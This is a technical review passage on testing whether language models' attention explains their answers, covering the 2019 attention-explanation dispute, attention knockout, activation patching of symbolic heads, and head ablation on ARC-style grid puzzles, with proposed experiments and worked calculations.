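Attention on the evidence is a much weaker sign of a correct answer in the first model than in the second. The models that read text in images seem to resemble the first. GPT-4o also seems to resemble it on grids, at least on Wu and colleagues' Move puzzles, where it located the block in 91% of cases and solved 13%. If it attended to the block whenever it could locate it, attention on the block would have accompanied a correct answer only about 14% of the time. Mistral-7B never gave the corners of a block correctly, so more of its errors may come from failing to find the block.

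### How much one focused map is worth

Suppose a researcher decides in advance how much lift counts as focused, then maps 50 solved grid puzzles and 50 unsolved ones. Suppose also that 60% of the solved puzzles and 50% of the unsolved ones have focused maps.

| | Focused | Not focused |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 30 | 20 |
| Unsolved | 25 | 25 |

The model solves half the puzzles in this set. It solves 30 of the 55 with a focused map, so a focused map raises the chance of a correct answer only to about 55%. An unfocused map lowers it to 44%. Someone who looked only at the solved puzzles would see focused maps for most of them and might well conclude that focus is a sign of success.

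The same calculation works for any success rate if it uses odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{solved}\mid\text{focused})}{P(\text{unsolved}\mid\text{focused})}=\frac{P(\text{solved})}{P(\text{unsolved})}\times\frac{0.6}{0.5}$$

A focused map multiplies the odds that the model solved the puzzle by 1.2. For a model that solves 10% of its puzzles, this raises the chance to about 12%. The link is stronger in *Mind's Eye*, where about 69% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones had more than a fifth of the attention on the correct option, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Attention above that level roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. Raising it from 50% to 90% would require focus to be nine times as common in solved puzzles as in unsolved ones.

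These figures are about solving a puzzle, which a model can do without finding the rule. To test whether focused attention goes with finding the rule, the researcher would have to sort the puzzles by success on several new grids instead of by one right answer.

A hundred maps are also too few to establish a gap of 10 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 29 points, so focus might be no more common in solved puzzles than in unsolved ones. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% probability would take nearly 400 of each.

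## Experiments that change attention weights

To find out whether a model's answers depend on its attention, a researcher has to change the attention weights and see whether the answers change. Even a strong correlation between focused attention and right answers wouldn't show this dependence. Experiments that changed the weights in small text classifiers led to a dispute in 2019 about whether attention maps explain anything. Most later work on transformers also uses text, but a study from October 2026 cuts attention on ARC-style grids.

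### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied an older type of model called a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and the model makes its prediction from that average. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

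To check the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by the effect of deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, against 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1. With a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, τ was about 0.65 on both datasets. The difference is probably because a BiLSTM's hidden state for one word also contains information about other words, as a transformer's does.

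Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a perfect standard. But gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

To check the predictions, the experiments kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the model's output by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another experiment searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, the original attention map highlighted "waste" and the new one highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The search found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was texts in which a few words settle the answer, such as the hospital records of patients with diabetes.

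Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients, but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The search had constructed those weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. The average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many different weightings will give the same output. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible. A plausible explanation isn't made false by another that fits equally well. Alternatives do matter if the explanation has to be faithful, but they should come from a model that computes them.

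Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones to see whether the learned weights improve performance. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could explain little of the model's performance there. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrains the model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention maps vary from that change alone. The maps varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less surprising that a search can find very different ones.

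For the third test, they trained complete "adversarial" models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. The fourth test, a diagnostic, gives the attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context, and measures how well that model classifies the texts.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
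|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than the adversarial ones on every task except anaemia, which is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary. But the adversarial model for full film reviews itself scored 0.905, as good as the original, although its weights were worse guides than equal weights. So a model can work well even when its attention map highlights unhelpful words, presumably because the hidden states of other words also contain the information it needs. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

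Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why people don't use saliency methods to find which words mattered, since these methods are designed for that purpose. An attention weight describes one step of the computation, whereas a gradient covers the whole path from input to output. Later tests by Ye and colleagues only partly support the preference for saliency methods, because the gradient methods were often unreliable too. Bastings and Filippova also doubt that a list of per-token scores can fully explain a complex model. They still consider the role of attention worth studying. An attention head can show where information moves even if its map ranks the importance of input tokens poorly.

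We can conclude from the dispute that trained attention weights contain real information, but that a map alone can't establish which inputs a prediction depended on. The exact figures are weak evidence about current language models because, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes, the studies mostly used classifiers rather than models that generate text. Bastings and Filippova also cite evidence that attention matters much more in translation, where equal weights seriously harm performance. A grid task resembles translation in that the model has to relate one sequence to another.

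### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout, which *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) credits to Mor Geva and colleagues (2023), stops chosen positions from reading other chosen positions. Let $T$ be the positions that do the reading and $S$ the positions they may no longer read. The researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with altered attention scores. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) gives the rule as

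$$\tilde s_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } i\in T \text{ and } j\in S\\ s_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the weights on $S$ disappear. The rest still have to add up to 1. If $S$ had a total weight of $A$, the softmax multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-A)$. For example, if a head gives 0.5 to the moved cells, 0.3 to a row break and 0.2 to the test grid, cutting off the moved cells raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The knockout thus removes one source of information and also amplifies the others.

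The tokens in $S$ stay in the prompt, and positions outside $T$ can still attend to them, so an important input can look unimportant. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, because tokens between the two already contained information from the question that could still reach the answer position.

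Researchers usually cut an attention link in every head across a few neighbouring layers, then move this window through the model. The result can depend on which layers they choose. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that blocking attention to the trigger tokens only in late layers had no effect, because the model had already read the trigger by layer 17. The signal weakened as the block extended back to that layer.

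A cut that hurts performance can also mislead, because any cut disturbs the model. Researchers therefore compare it with cuts that should matter less. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of links in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cuts links to a word that should be irrelevant, and also repeats the original cut in the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. *Direct or Mediated?* mainly uses examples that the model normally gets right, because the effect of a cut on a wrong answer is hard to interpret.

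Redirection forces a head to attend to a particular position. This allows a more specific prediction than a drop in accuracy, because the answer should change to match the new position.

### Three tests on transformers

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). The models had two layers with one head each. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The second-layer head gave that bracket 0.98 to 0.997 of its attention, compared with about 0.013 for an even spread.

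Cutting this link lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open, leaving it close to chance, at 4.6% with 20 types of bracket and between 2% and 3% with 40. Cutting a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. In this model, the attention map did identify what the answer depended on.

Sharma and colleagues could also partly read from the hidden states how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two positions were in the nesting. Their estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing the two main directions for distance had no effect either, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 0.2. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't use depth or distance for its predictions.

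But a further test in the same paper shows that "unused" is too strong. Removing the matching directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, although the paper doesn't report a comparison with random directions for this test. The original measurements came from hidden states in the final layer, so the model may use the information to direct its attention and then no longer need it.

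The mechanism also varied between training runs. One run did the matching in the first layer instead of the second. In a related subject-verb agreement task, cutting the link between subject and verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. The fourth run failed only when the researchers cut the link in both layers.

The result is less clear-cut in a larger model. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, all four of which tend to attend from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" (the flower) or "made" (the bed). At the verb, they forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, which is "bed" in this example.

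The model's preference was measured on a scale from 0 (it continues as if the bed were the only noun) to 1 (it continues as if the flower were). The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. If these heads determined what the model treats as the subject, the average should have fallen below 0.5.

They also compared the four heads with random sets of four other heads. For each set, they measured how much the predictions differed when they forced attention onto the subject and when they forced it onto the wrong noun. In 100,000 simulations that resampled the sentences and the random heads, the random heads had the larger effect 12.32% of the time when the measure used pairs of continuations, and 3.46% of the time when it used all possible next words. Only the second result passes the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that the four heads have a special influence is mixed.

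The sample is small and the model is old, but the experiment is still a reason not to infer a head's function from a neat pattern. The model may have information about the subject elsewhere. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that such experiments generally find this tension between specialised heads and redundancy. The bracket models had only one head per layer, so the information had few other routes.

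In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues found heads with much more influence. They showed a model ten labelled words and, without changing the text, added a vector representing a concept to the hidden state of one word. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". In each of three models, they found one or two heads whose output mattered for naming the right position.

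Next, they altered one position but made these heads attend only to the token just after a different position. The table gives percentages averaged over six ways of labelling the words.

| Model | Heads redirected | Names the redirected position | Names the altered position | Names another position | Answers "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 63.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 70.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 17.9 |
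| Gemma-3-12B | 2 | 36.0 | 27.6 | 5.5 | 30.8 |

Qwen and Llama named the redirected position much more often than the one that was truly altered. Without redirection, Qwen named the altered position in only 54% of trials and Llama in 44%, so redirecting attention to a position made these models more likely to name it than actually altering it did. One reason may be that a head rarely puts all its weight on one token without intervention. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the altered position more often than the redirected one (47% against 36%) when the labels were 0 to 9 in order.

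The different ways of choosing heads probably explain part of the contrast with GPT-2. Zou and colleagues chose heads because changing their output changed the model's answer, whereas Timkey and Linzen used heads that earlier researchers had identified by where they attend. The tasks and models also differ, so we can't separate the effect of head choice by comparing these two studies.

The heads in the introspection study normally attended to the token after the altered word rather than the word itself. If something similar happens on grids, a head could get information about a moved 7 from the comma or cell that follows it. The lift on changed cells would then be low even though the head was passing on the relevant information.

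### Cutting attention on a grid task

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, used knockout on an ARC-style puzzle. They had fine-tuned three small models, including Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles made by programs that can generate many versions of the same rule. They divided a prompt into the system message, the examples and the test grid, and blocked attention to one part at a time in windows of five layers. They measured how much the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens changed.

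In Qwen, blocking attention to the examples in early layers made the correct answer more likely, while blocking it after about layer 13 made the correct answer less likely. A second model depended strongly on the system message around layers 5 to 9. In the third, which has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, the examples helped from roughly layer 3 to layer 17.

Nishat and colleagues also measured how concentrated the models' attention was during two puzzles that every model solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones. In Qwen, the concentration was almost the same after either training. In the encoder-decoder model, attention in the later layers was much more concentrated after training on large grids. Two puzzles are too few to show whether concentration is associated with success, and the researchers present all of these results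 as exploratory.

Their cuts remove all the examples at once, so they don't show whether the answer depended on the changed cells. The average over the whole answer also includes many routine background cells. A more precise experiment could use the sliding-block puzzle, with slightly larger grids and a second, unmoved block of the same size in each one. It would go as follows:

1. Collect puzzles that the model solves, and find the first output cell where the correct rule and "slide to the right edge" give different values (a 6 and a 0 in the original puzzle).
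2. At the position just before that cell, record the log odds of the 6 against the 0.
3. Block this position's attention to the coloured cells of the moving block in all the examples, and record the log odds again. Three examples with a two-cell block contain 12 such cells, counting inputs and outputs.
4. Undo the block, and do the same with the 12 coloured cells of the unmoved block.
5. Repeat this for each window of layers and for many puzzles, then compare the two effects within each puzzle.

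Suppose the model normally gives the 6 a probability of 0.9 and the 0 a probability of 0.1, which is a log odds of 2.2. If the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4 without attention to the moving block, the log odds fall by 1.8. If they change to 0.87 and 0.13 without attention to the unmoved block, the log odds fall by 0.3. The difference of 1.5 is evidence that the answer position relies on the changed cells in particular. The two blocks should trade roles in half of the puzzles so that colour and location don't cause the difference.

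The comparison can still be unfair if the moving block already received more attention, because cutting it off increases the remaining weights more. Reporting how much attention each cut removes would show whether this happened. The black cells that the block enters or leaves also change, but they need a separate comparison with unchanged black cells.

If neither cut has much effect, the model may have collected the information earlier, so the researcher should try other links.

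| Reading position | Position it can no longer read | What the cut tests |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the answer cell | Moving block in the examples | Whether the answer step reads the changed cells directly |
| Moving block in an example's output | The same block in that example's input | Whether the model relates the two positions |
| Test grid | All examples | Whether information about the rule reaches the answer through the test grid |
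| All later positions | Moving block in the examples | Whether the model needs these cells by any route |

The last cut, made in every layer, is essentially the erasure that Ye and colleagues used. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reading position should be where the model first writes the distance or direction.

To test which of the two rules the model had found, the researcher could stop it from attending to the moving block in the first example, the example that distinguishes the two rules, and leave the rest of its attention unchanged. The 6 should then become less likely relative to the 0, unless "two to the right" was already the model's default. The researcher could also redirect attention to test whether it determines the distance. If a head attends to the column where the 7s end up, forcing it to attend one column further left should make the model write the 6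 one column further left.

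## Experiments that patch or remove attention heads

Besides cutting the links through which a head receives information, researchers can remove the head's output (ablation) or replace it with the output the same head produced for another prompt (activation patching). With a well-chosen pair of prompts, patching can show whether a head passes on the rule or only the answer. Most of these experiments use short sequences of words or simple pictures, but one from October 2026 also removes heads from models working on ARC puzzles.

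### Two prompts with the same answer

To patch a head, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on another prompt, replaces the head's output at a chosen position with the stored one, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the answer changes as predicted, the head carries information that differs between the two prompts. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, requires that the model answer both prompts correctly and that the two answers differ.

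Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, deliberately break the condition that the answers differ. Each prompt contains two complete triples of random tokens and an incomplete one for the model to finish. The triples follow one of two rules. Under ABA the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second.

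```
Prompt 1 (ABA)          Prompt 2 (ABB)
iac ^ ilege ^ iac       ilege ^ iac ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest      yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^              ixe ^ ks ^
```

The right answer to both prompts is "ks". If a head carries only this answer, copying its output from prompt 2 into prompt 1 changes nothing. If it carries the rule, the model should treat prompt 1 as ABB and write "ixe". Since "ixe" is wrong for both original prompts, a head that carries only the answer can't explain this change.

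The score for a head is the change in the difference between two logits:

$$s=\big(f(c_1^*)[\text{ixe}]-f(c_1^*)[\text{ks}]\big)-\big(f(c_1)[\text{ixe}]-f(c_1)[\text{ks}]\big)$$

$c_1$ is prompt 1, $c_1^*$ is the same prompt with the patch, and $f(c)[y]$ is the logit of token $y$. Suppose the logits of "ixe" and "ks" are 8 and 12 before the patch and 10 and 11 after it. The score is −1 − (−4) = 3, which means the patch multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 20. The model would still write "ks", so patching one head can give a high score without changing the answer.

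To find heads that carry the token itself, Yang and colleagues keep the rule the same but swap the two tokens of the unfinished triple, which changes the answer from "ks" to "ixe". A head that carries only the rule should then have no effect.

### Three groups of heads

Llama-3.1-70B answered 95% of these prompts correctly. Yang and colleagues patched its 5,120 attention heads (80 layers of 64) one at a time. They kept only heads with scores so high that the chance of even one false positive among all 5,120 was below 5%. These heads fell into three groups.

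| Group | Position patched | What the heads seem to do | Where they should attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads (early layers) | Third token of each example | Turn a token into its role, A or B | To the matching token in the same example |
| Symbolic induction heads (middle layers) | End of the prompt | Continue the pattern of roles | To the third token of each example |
| Retrieval heads (late layers) | End of the prompt | Fetch the token that has this role | To that token in the unfinished triple |

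The researchers read the heads' attention patterns only after this step, and the patterns largely matched the predictions in the last column. They were clearer in the second example than in the first. The maps leave out the start-of-text token, which is often an attention sink, and give more weight to heads with higher causal scores. In Yang and colleagues' original version, the maps cover the ten highest-scoring heads of each group. In the extended version, they cover all heads that passed the statistical test. The patterns match the predictions in both versions.

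The order of the steps matters because, among 5,120 heads, some will attend from the third token to the first for unrelated reasons. Attention patterns can also lead researchers to the wrong heads. Researchers identify ordinary induction heads by how strongly they attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Heads' scores on that measure correlated at only 0.11 with their causal scores as symbolic induction heads.

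Averaging attention over all heads would hide nearly everything that Yang and colleagues found. If 30 heads each give 0.3 of their attention to the predicted token and the other 5,090 each give it 0.02, the average is 0.0216. It would be 0.02 if the 30 heads were like the rest, and nobody would notice that difference on a heatmap.

Even a map of the right heads can miss the important step if it covers only the answer position. The symbol abstraction heads compare tokens inside each example, long before the end of the prompt. On a grid, the corresponding comparison might happen at the cells of the example outputs. The retrieval heads attend to the unfinished triple, which corresponds to the test grid, so a map of these heads would show little attention to the examples, even though the model needed the examples to find the rule.

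To test whether the model needs the heads, Yang and colleagues removed them in order of their scores. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. They conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient. The experiments don't show that the heads are sufficient, because patching changes one head while the rest of the model keeps running, and nobody tested whether these heads could do the task without the others.

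The heads' outputs are also less abstract than their names suggest. The researchers compared the outputs of symbol abstraction heads across prompts. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.56 with the pattern expected from the tokens' roles and at 0.24 with the pattern expected from the tokens themselves. For retrieval heads, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.35.

The researchers repeated the patching on 12 other models. The GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had few symbol abstraction heads or none, while every model that did well had all three groups of heads. The groups also appeared on letter puzzles, such as turning i j k into i j l, and on word analogies. But heads that scored high on one word analogy did not reliably score high on another word analogy or on the other tasks. A researcher who finds the heads for ABA therefore can't assume the same heads compute how far a block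 moves.

### Heads that are there before the model succeeds

A model can have these heads and still fail. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, looked for them in Gemma 2-2B, a small model that solves 17% of ABA prompts after one example and 99% after ten. All three groups were already detectable after one example, with largely the same leading heads as after ten, but their scores were lower, in one case by a factor of eight.

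Wessel then copied the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, which raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. Some of this gain could come from copying the answer, because the prompts shared tokens and the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching only the symbolic induction heads raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83% whether or not the prompts shared tokens, so these heads must have supplied something more general than a particular word.

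Patching works even when the prompt contains no examples. Given only the first two tokens of a triple, Gemma followed the ABA rule, which repeats the first token, 1% of the time. Patches from ten ABA examples raised this to 56%, and patches from ABB examples made it repeat the second token instead. Patching random heads left ABA accuracy below 1%.

Transplants like these could help explain failures on grids. For instance, the saliency map of Mistral's failed Move puzzle did not show whether the model had detected the movement. If transplanting outputs from a prompt with more examples corrected the answer, the later steps would be working and the model would have lacked a clear enough signal about the rule. But the experiment needs a prompt on which the model succeeds, and there may be no such prompt for Mistral.

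### How such heads arise in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on prompts containing one ABA or ABB example followed by an unfinished triple. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, and the model that Li and Webb examined in detail had three in an early layer. To measure how much a model relied on abstract roles, they computed the average hidden state at the example's third token under each rule. They then added the difference between these averages to the model's hidden states on new prompts and measured the flip rate, which is the share of prompts for which the model gave the answer that the opposite rule requires.

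| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | about 0% |
| 100,000 different prompts | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens, 2 rules | close to 100% |
| Every token can be A or B | 98% |
| Every token is always A or always B | about 0% |

The models trained on only 200 prompts failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is expected. The models trained on 100 tokens and two rules answered new prompts correctly but still hardly ever flipped, apparently because they had learned statistics about particular tokens. When Li and Webb trained models of this kind on tokens with fixed roles and then reversed the roles, the models failed. The flip rate of the small-vocabulary models rose sharply when training continued far beyond the point of high accuracy. Two models can therefore give the same correct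 answers when only one of them represents the roles, and the difference appears only after an intervention or on carefully chosen new prompts.

A plain network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs, so attention was unnecessary. Such a network has no attention map, although it uses the same kind of abstract role.

The study explains only part of what Yang and colleagues found in Llama. The small models applied the rule by gradually rotating the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules, and uncertainty about which one applies, would produce these heads, but they haven't tested this.

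### Matching objects or relations

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) used a test from developmental psychology with pictures instead of words. The model sees two sample pictures with the same made-up name, such as XXX, and chooses which of two other pictures is also an XXX. Each sample might show a small object, a large one and another small one. One candidate shows new objects in the same pattern, and the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Young children tend to match the objects, while adults tend to match the relation between them.

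When answering without written reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini chose the relation 32% of the time, GPT-5.4 100%, and the open model Gemma-4-26B 99.7%. In models like Gemma, whose hidden states could be examined, the early layers mostly grouped the four pictures by their objects, while later layers grouped them by relation. The researchers conclude that two sets of components compete, and that a direct answer depends on which set is stronger.

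Minegishi and colleagues patched heads in Gemma-4-26B to find which ones affect the choice between the relational match and the object match. They used pairs of prompts in which the relational match was Image A in one and Image B in the other. Most heads had almost no effect, but two stood out. Patching head 12 in layer 28, the next-to-last layer, lowered the log odds of the relational answer by 1.02. Patching head 11 in layer 12 raised them, so the researchers take that head to favour the object match. In Gemma-4-31B, patching the strongest relational head, which was also in the next-to-last layer, lowered the log odds by 11.7.

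They also set the outputs of the top relational heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero and gave the model 30 trials, each in both orders, for 60 choices in all.

| Relational choices (%) | No head removed | Top head removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 100 | 86.7 | 50 |
| With written reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model no longer needed these heads when it wrote out its reasoning. It could presumably describe the pattern in words and then answer from its own text. This seriously limits how far such findings apply to the best ARC solvers, which usually reason at length before they answer. A head that decides the direct answer, and any map of that head, may be irrelevant once the model writes out its reasoning.

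### The relation or the letter

The two prompts in each pair differ in both the position of the relational match and the correct letter. A head that carried only "the answer is A" would therefore have the same effect as one that carried the relation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which divides multiple-choice answering into choosing an option and then linking it to its symbol, describes earlier work on such heads. These "Correct Letter Heads" attend from the end of the prompt to the right label. A head in the next-to-last layer could plausibly be one of them.

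The 50% score after three heads were removed suggests the same thing. If relational heads compete with object heads, removing the relational ones should make the model choose the relation much less than half the time. It chose the relation in exactly 30 of 60 cases. A model that always gives the same letter would get exactly this score, because every trial appears in both orders, whereas random guessing would get it only about one time in ten. Minegishi and colleagues could check for this by counting how often the damaged model answered A. They also report no comparison with removing random heads on this task, so the drop might partly reflect general damage.

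Patching between two prompts with the same correct answer would show whether a head carries the answer's letter or the samples' pattern. Suppose the samples in the first prompt show small-large-small, Image A shows the same pattern, and Image B shows small-small-large. The second prompt swaps the two patterns throughout, so A is still correct. Patching a head from the first prompt into the second should leave the answer unchanged if the head carries the letter, but switch it to B if the head carries the samples' pattern.

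### Removing the heads on ARC puzzles

ARC answers contain no option letters, so if removing the relational heads lowered accuracy on ARC, that would show that the heads do more than pick A or B. Minegishi and colleagues tested Gemma-4-26B on 66 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and Gemma-4-31B on 80, with the grids as coloured pictures and the answer as rows of digits. They removed either the three strongest relational heads from the matching task or, for comparison, three random heads. In both models, removing the relational heads lowered cell accuracy more than removing random ones.

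This is the most direct evidence so far that heads chosen by their causal effect on a simpler task also matter on ARC grids. The researchers chose the heads before testing on ARC, so they couldn't pick the ones that gave the best result there. They didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, but the prompt left room for some. If the models did reason step by step, that probably made the effect smaller.

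But the comparison with random heads is weak. For Gemma-4-26B, the relational heads were compared with only three random sets, so they would have a one in four chance of doing the most damage even if they were no different from any other three heads. The random heads could also come from any layer, whereas two of the three relational heads in each model are in the next-to-last one. Heads that late may help to produce any answer, whether a letter or a digit. Yang and colleagues used a stricter control by removing other heads from the same layers. The researchers also list three object heads for Gemma but leave them out of the comparison they plot. If removing those heads did less damage than removing the relational ones, the case for a relational role would be stronger.

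The measure of success is also a problem. The intact Gemma-4-26B got every cell right, as ARC requires, on only about 23% of tasks. Minegishi and colleagues say that exact matches fall close to zero in every condition, so they use cell accuracy instead. This is the share of cells that are right, or zero if the answer has the wrong dimensions.

Cell accuracy is least sensitive to the failure that matters most here, which is losing the rule. In a puzzle where the rule changes 12 of 100 cells, a model that loses the rule and copies the test grid unchanged still scores 88%. A model that applies the rule correctly but leaves out the last row scores zero, because its grid has the wrong dimensions. If removing the heads caused this error in five of the 66 tasks, the average could fall by as much as 7.6 percentage points without any loss of the rule. Reporting grids with the wrong dimensions separately,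 and scoring only the cells that the rule changes, would make the result much easier to interpret.

### What a removal measures

Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one layer's attention heads are removed, a later layer often seems to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, other components have made up about 0.3.

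Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new needs to switch on. In their account, some later components already work against the important one in the intact model, and when its signal disappears, so does their opposition. They tested four models on true-or-false statements and varied the strength of the signal in one or two important neurons. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is none, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

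$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes without the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is its response to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma_r$, meaning they opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues selected components connected with words for true and false, so the proportion may differ among other components.

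Suppose, for example, that a head adds 3 to the right answer's lead, a counterweight subtracts 1 and everything else adds 1, so the lead is 3. If the head is removed, the counterweight stops subtracting and the lead is 1. Removing the head lowers the lead by only 2, although the head contributes 3. In a model with many counterweights or backups, a head that carries the rule might seem to hardly matter.

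Setting an output to zero can err in the other direction. Suppose a head's output along some dimension is 4 when the answer is A and 2 when it is B, so the neutral value is 3. Zero is 3 below neutral, three times the normal signal for B. The model might then answer B every time and score 50% over the two orders. Minegishi and colleagues set their heads to zero, so this could have produced the 50% in their matching test even if the heads did carry the relation. Replacing each head's output with its average over the two orders would be a gentler test.

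### From triples to grids

ABA and ABB are much simpler than most ARC rules. The model only has to choose between two tokens already in the prompt, while a grid rule may require it to compute a new position and then write dozens of cells. Wessel compares the task to a three-column table with a copy operation and leaves open whether the results extend to richer reasoning. A token's position within its example also helps the symbolic induction heads find the matching token in other examples. This matching is harder on grids, where examples can differ in size.

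The prompt design carries over well to grid tasks, though. In the two prompts below, a coloured cell moves right by a fixed distance in a single-row grid.

```
Prompt 1 (three right)    Prompt 2 (two right)
700000 → 000700           070000 → 000700
009000 → 000009           000900 → 000009
060000 →                  006000 →
```

Both prompts have the same example outputs and the same answer, 000060. The effect of patching a head from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should depend on what the head carries.

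| What the head carries | Expected answer to prompt 1 after the patch |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | 000060, as before |
| The distance | 000600 |
| The starting column of the 6 | 000006 |

A good place to look for the distance is just before the fourth cell, which is 0 in both original answers and both test grids. A head that copies the same column of the test grid therefore can't produce the effect. The score is the change in the difference between the logit of 6 and the logit of 0. Patching at the coloured cells of the example outputs would test for an earlier step, in which the model compares each output with its input. The attention patterns of the highest-scoring heads could then confirm or contradict a specific prediction, such as that these heads attend from the 7 in the output to the 7 in the input.

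### Cost and access

Patching takes far more computation than computing a saliency map, because a full search needs a separate forward pass for every head. The table compares the number of passes each method needs for one prompt and one output token.

| Method | Gemma 2-2B (208 heads) | Llama-3.1-70B (5,120 heads) | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 1 forward | 1 forward | Attention weights |
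| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients |
| Erasure of three examples | 4 forward | 4 forward | Output probabilities |
| Patching each head at one position | 210 forward | 5,122 forward | Internal activations |

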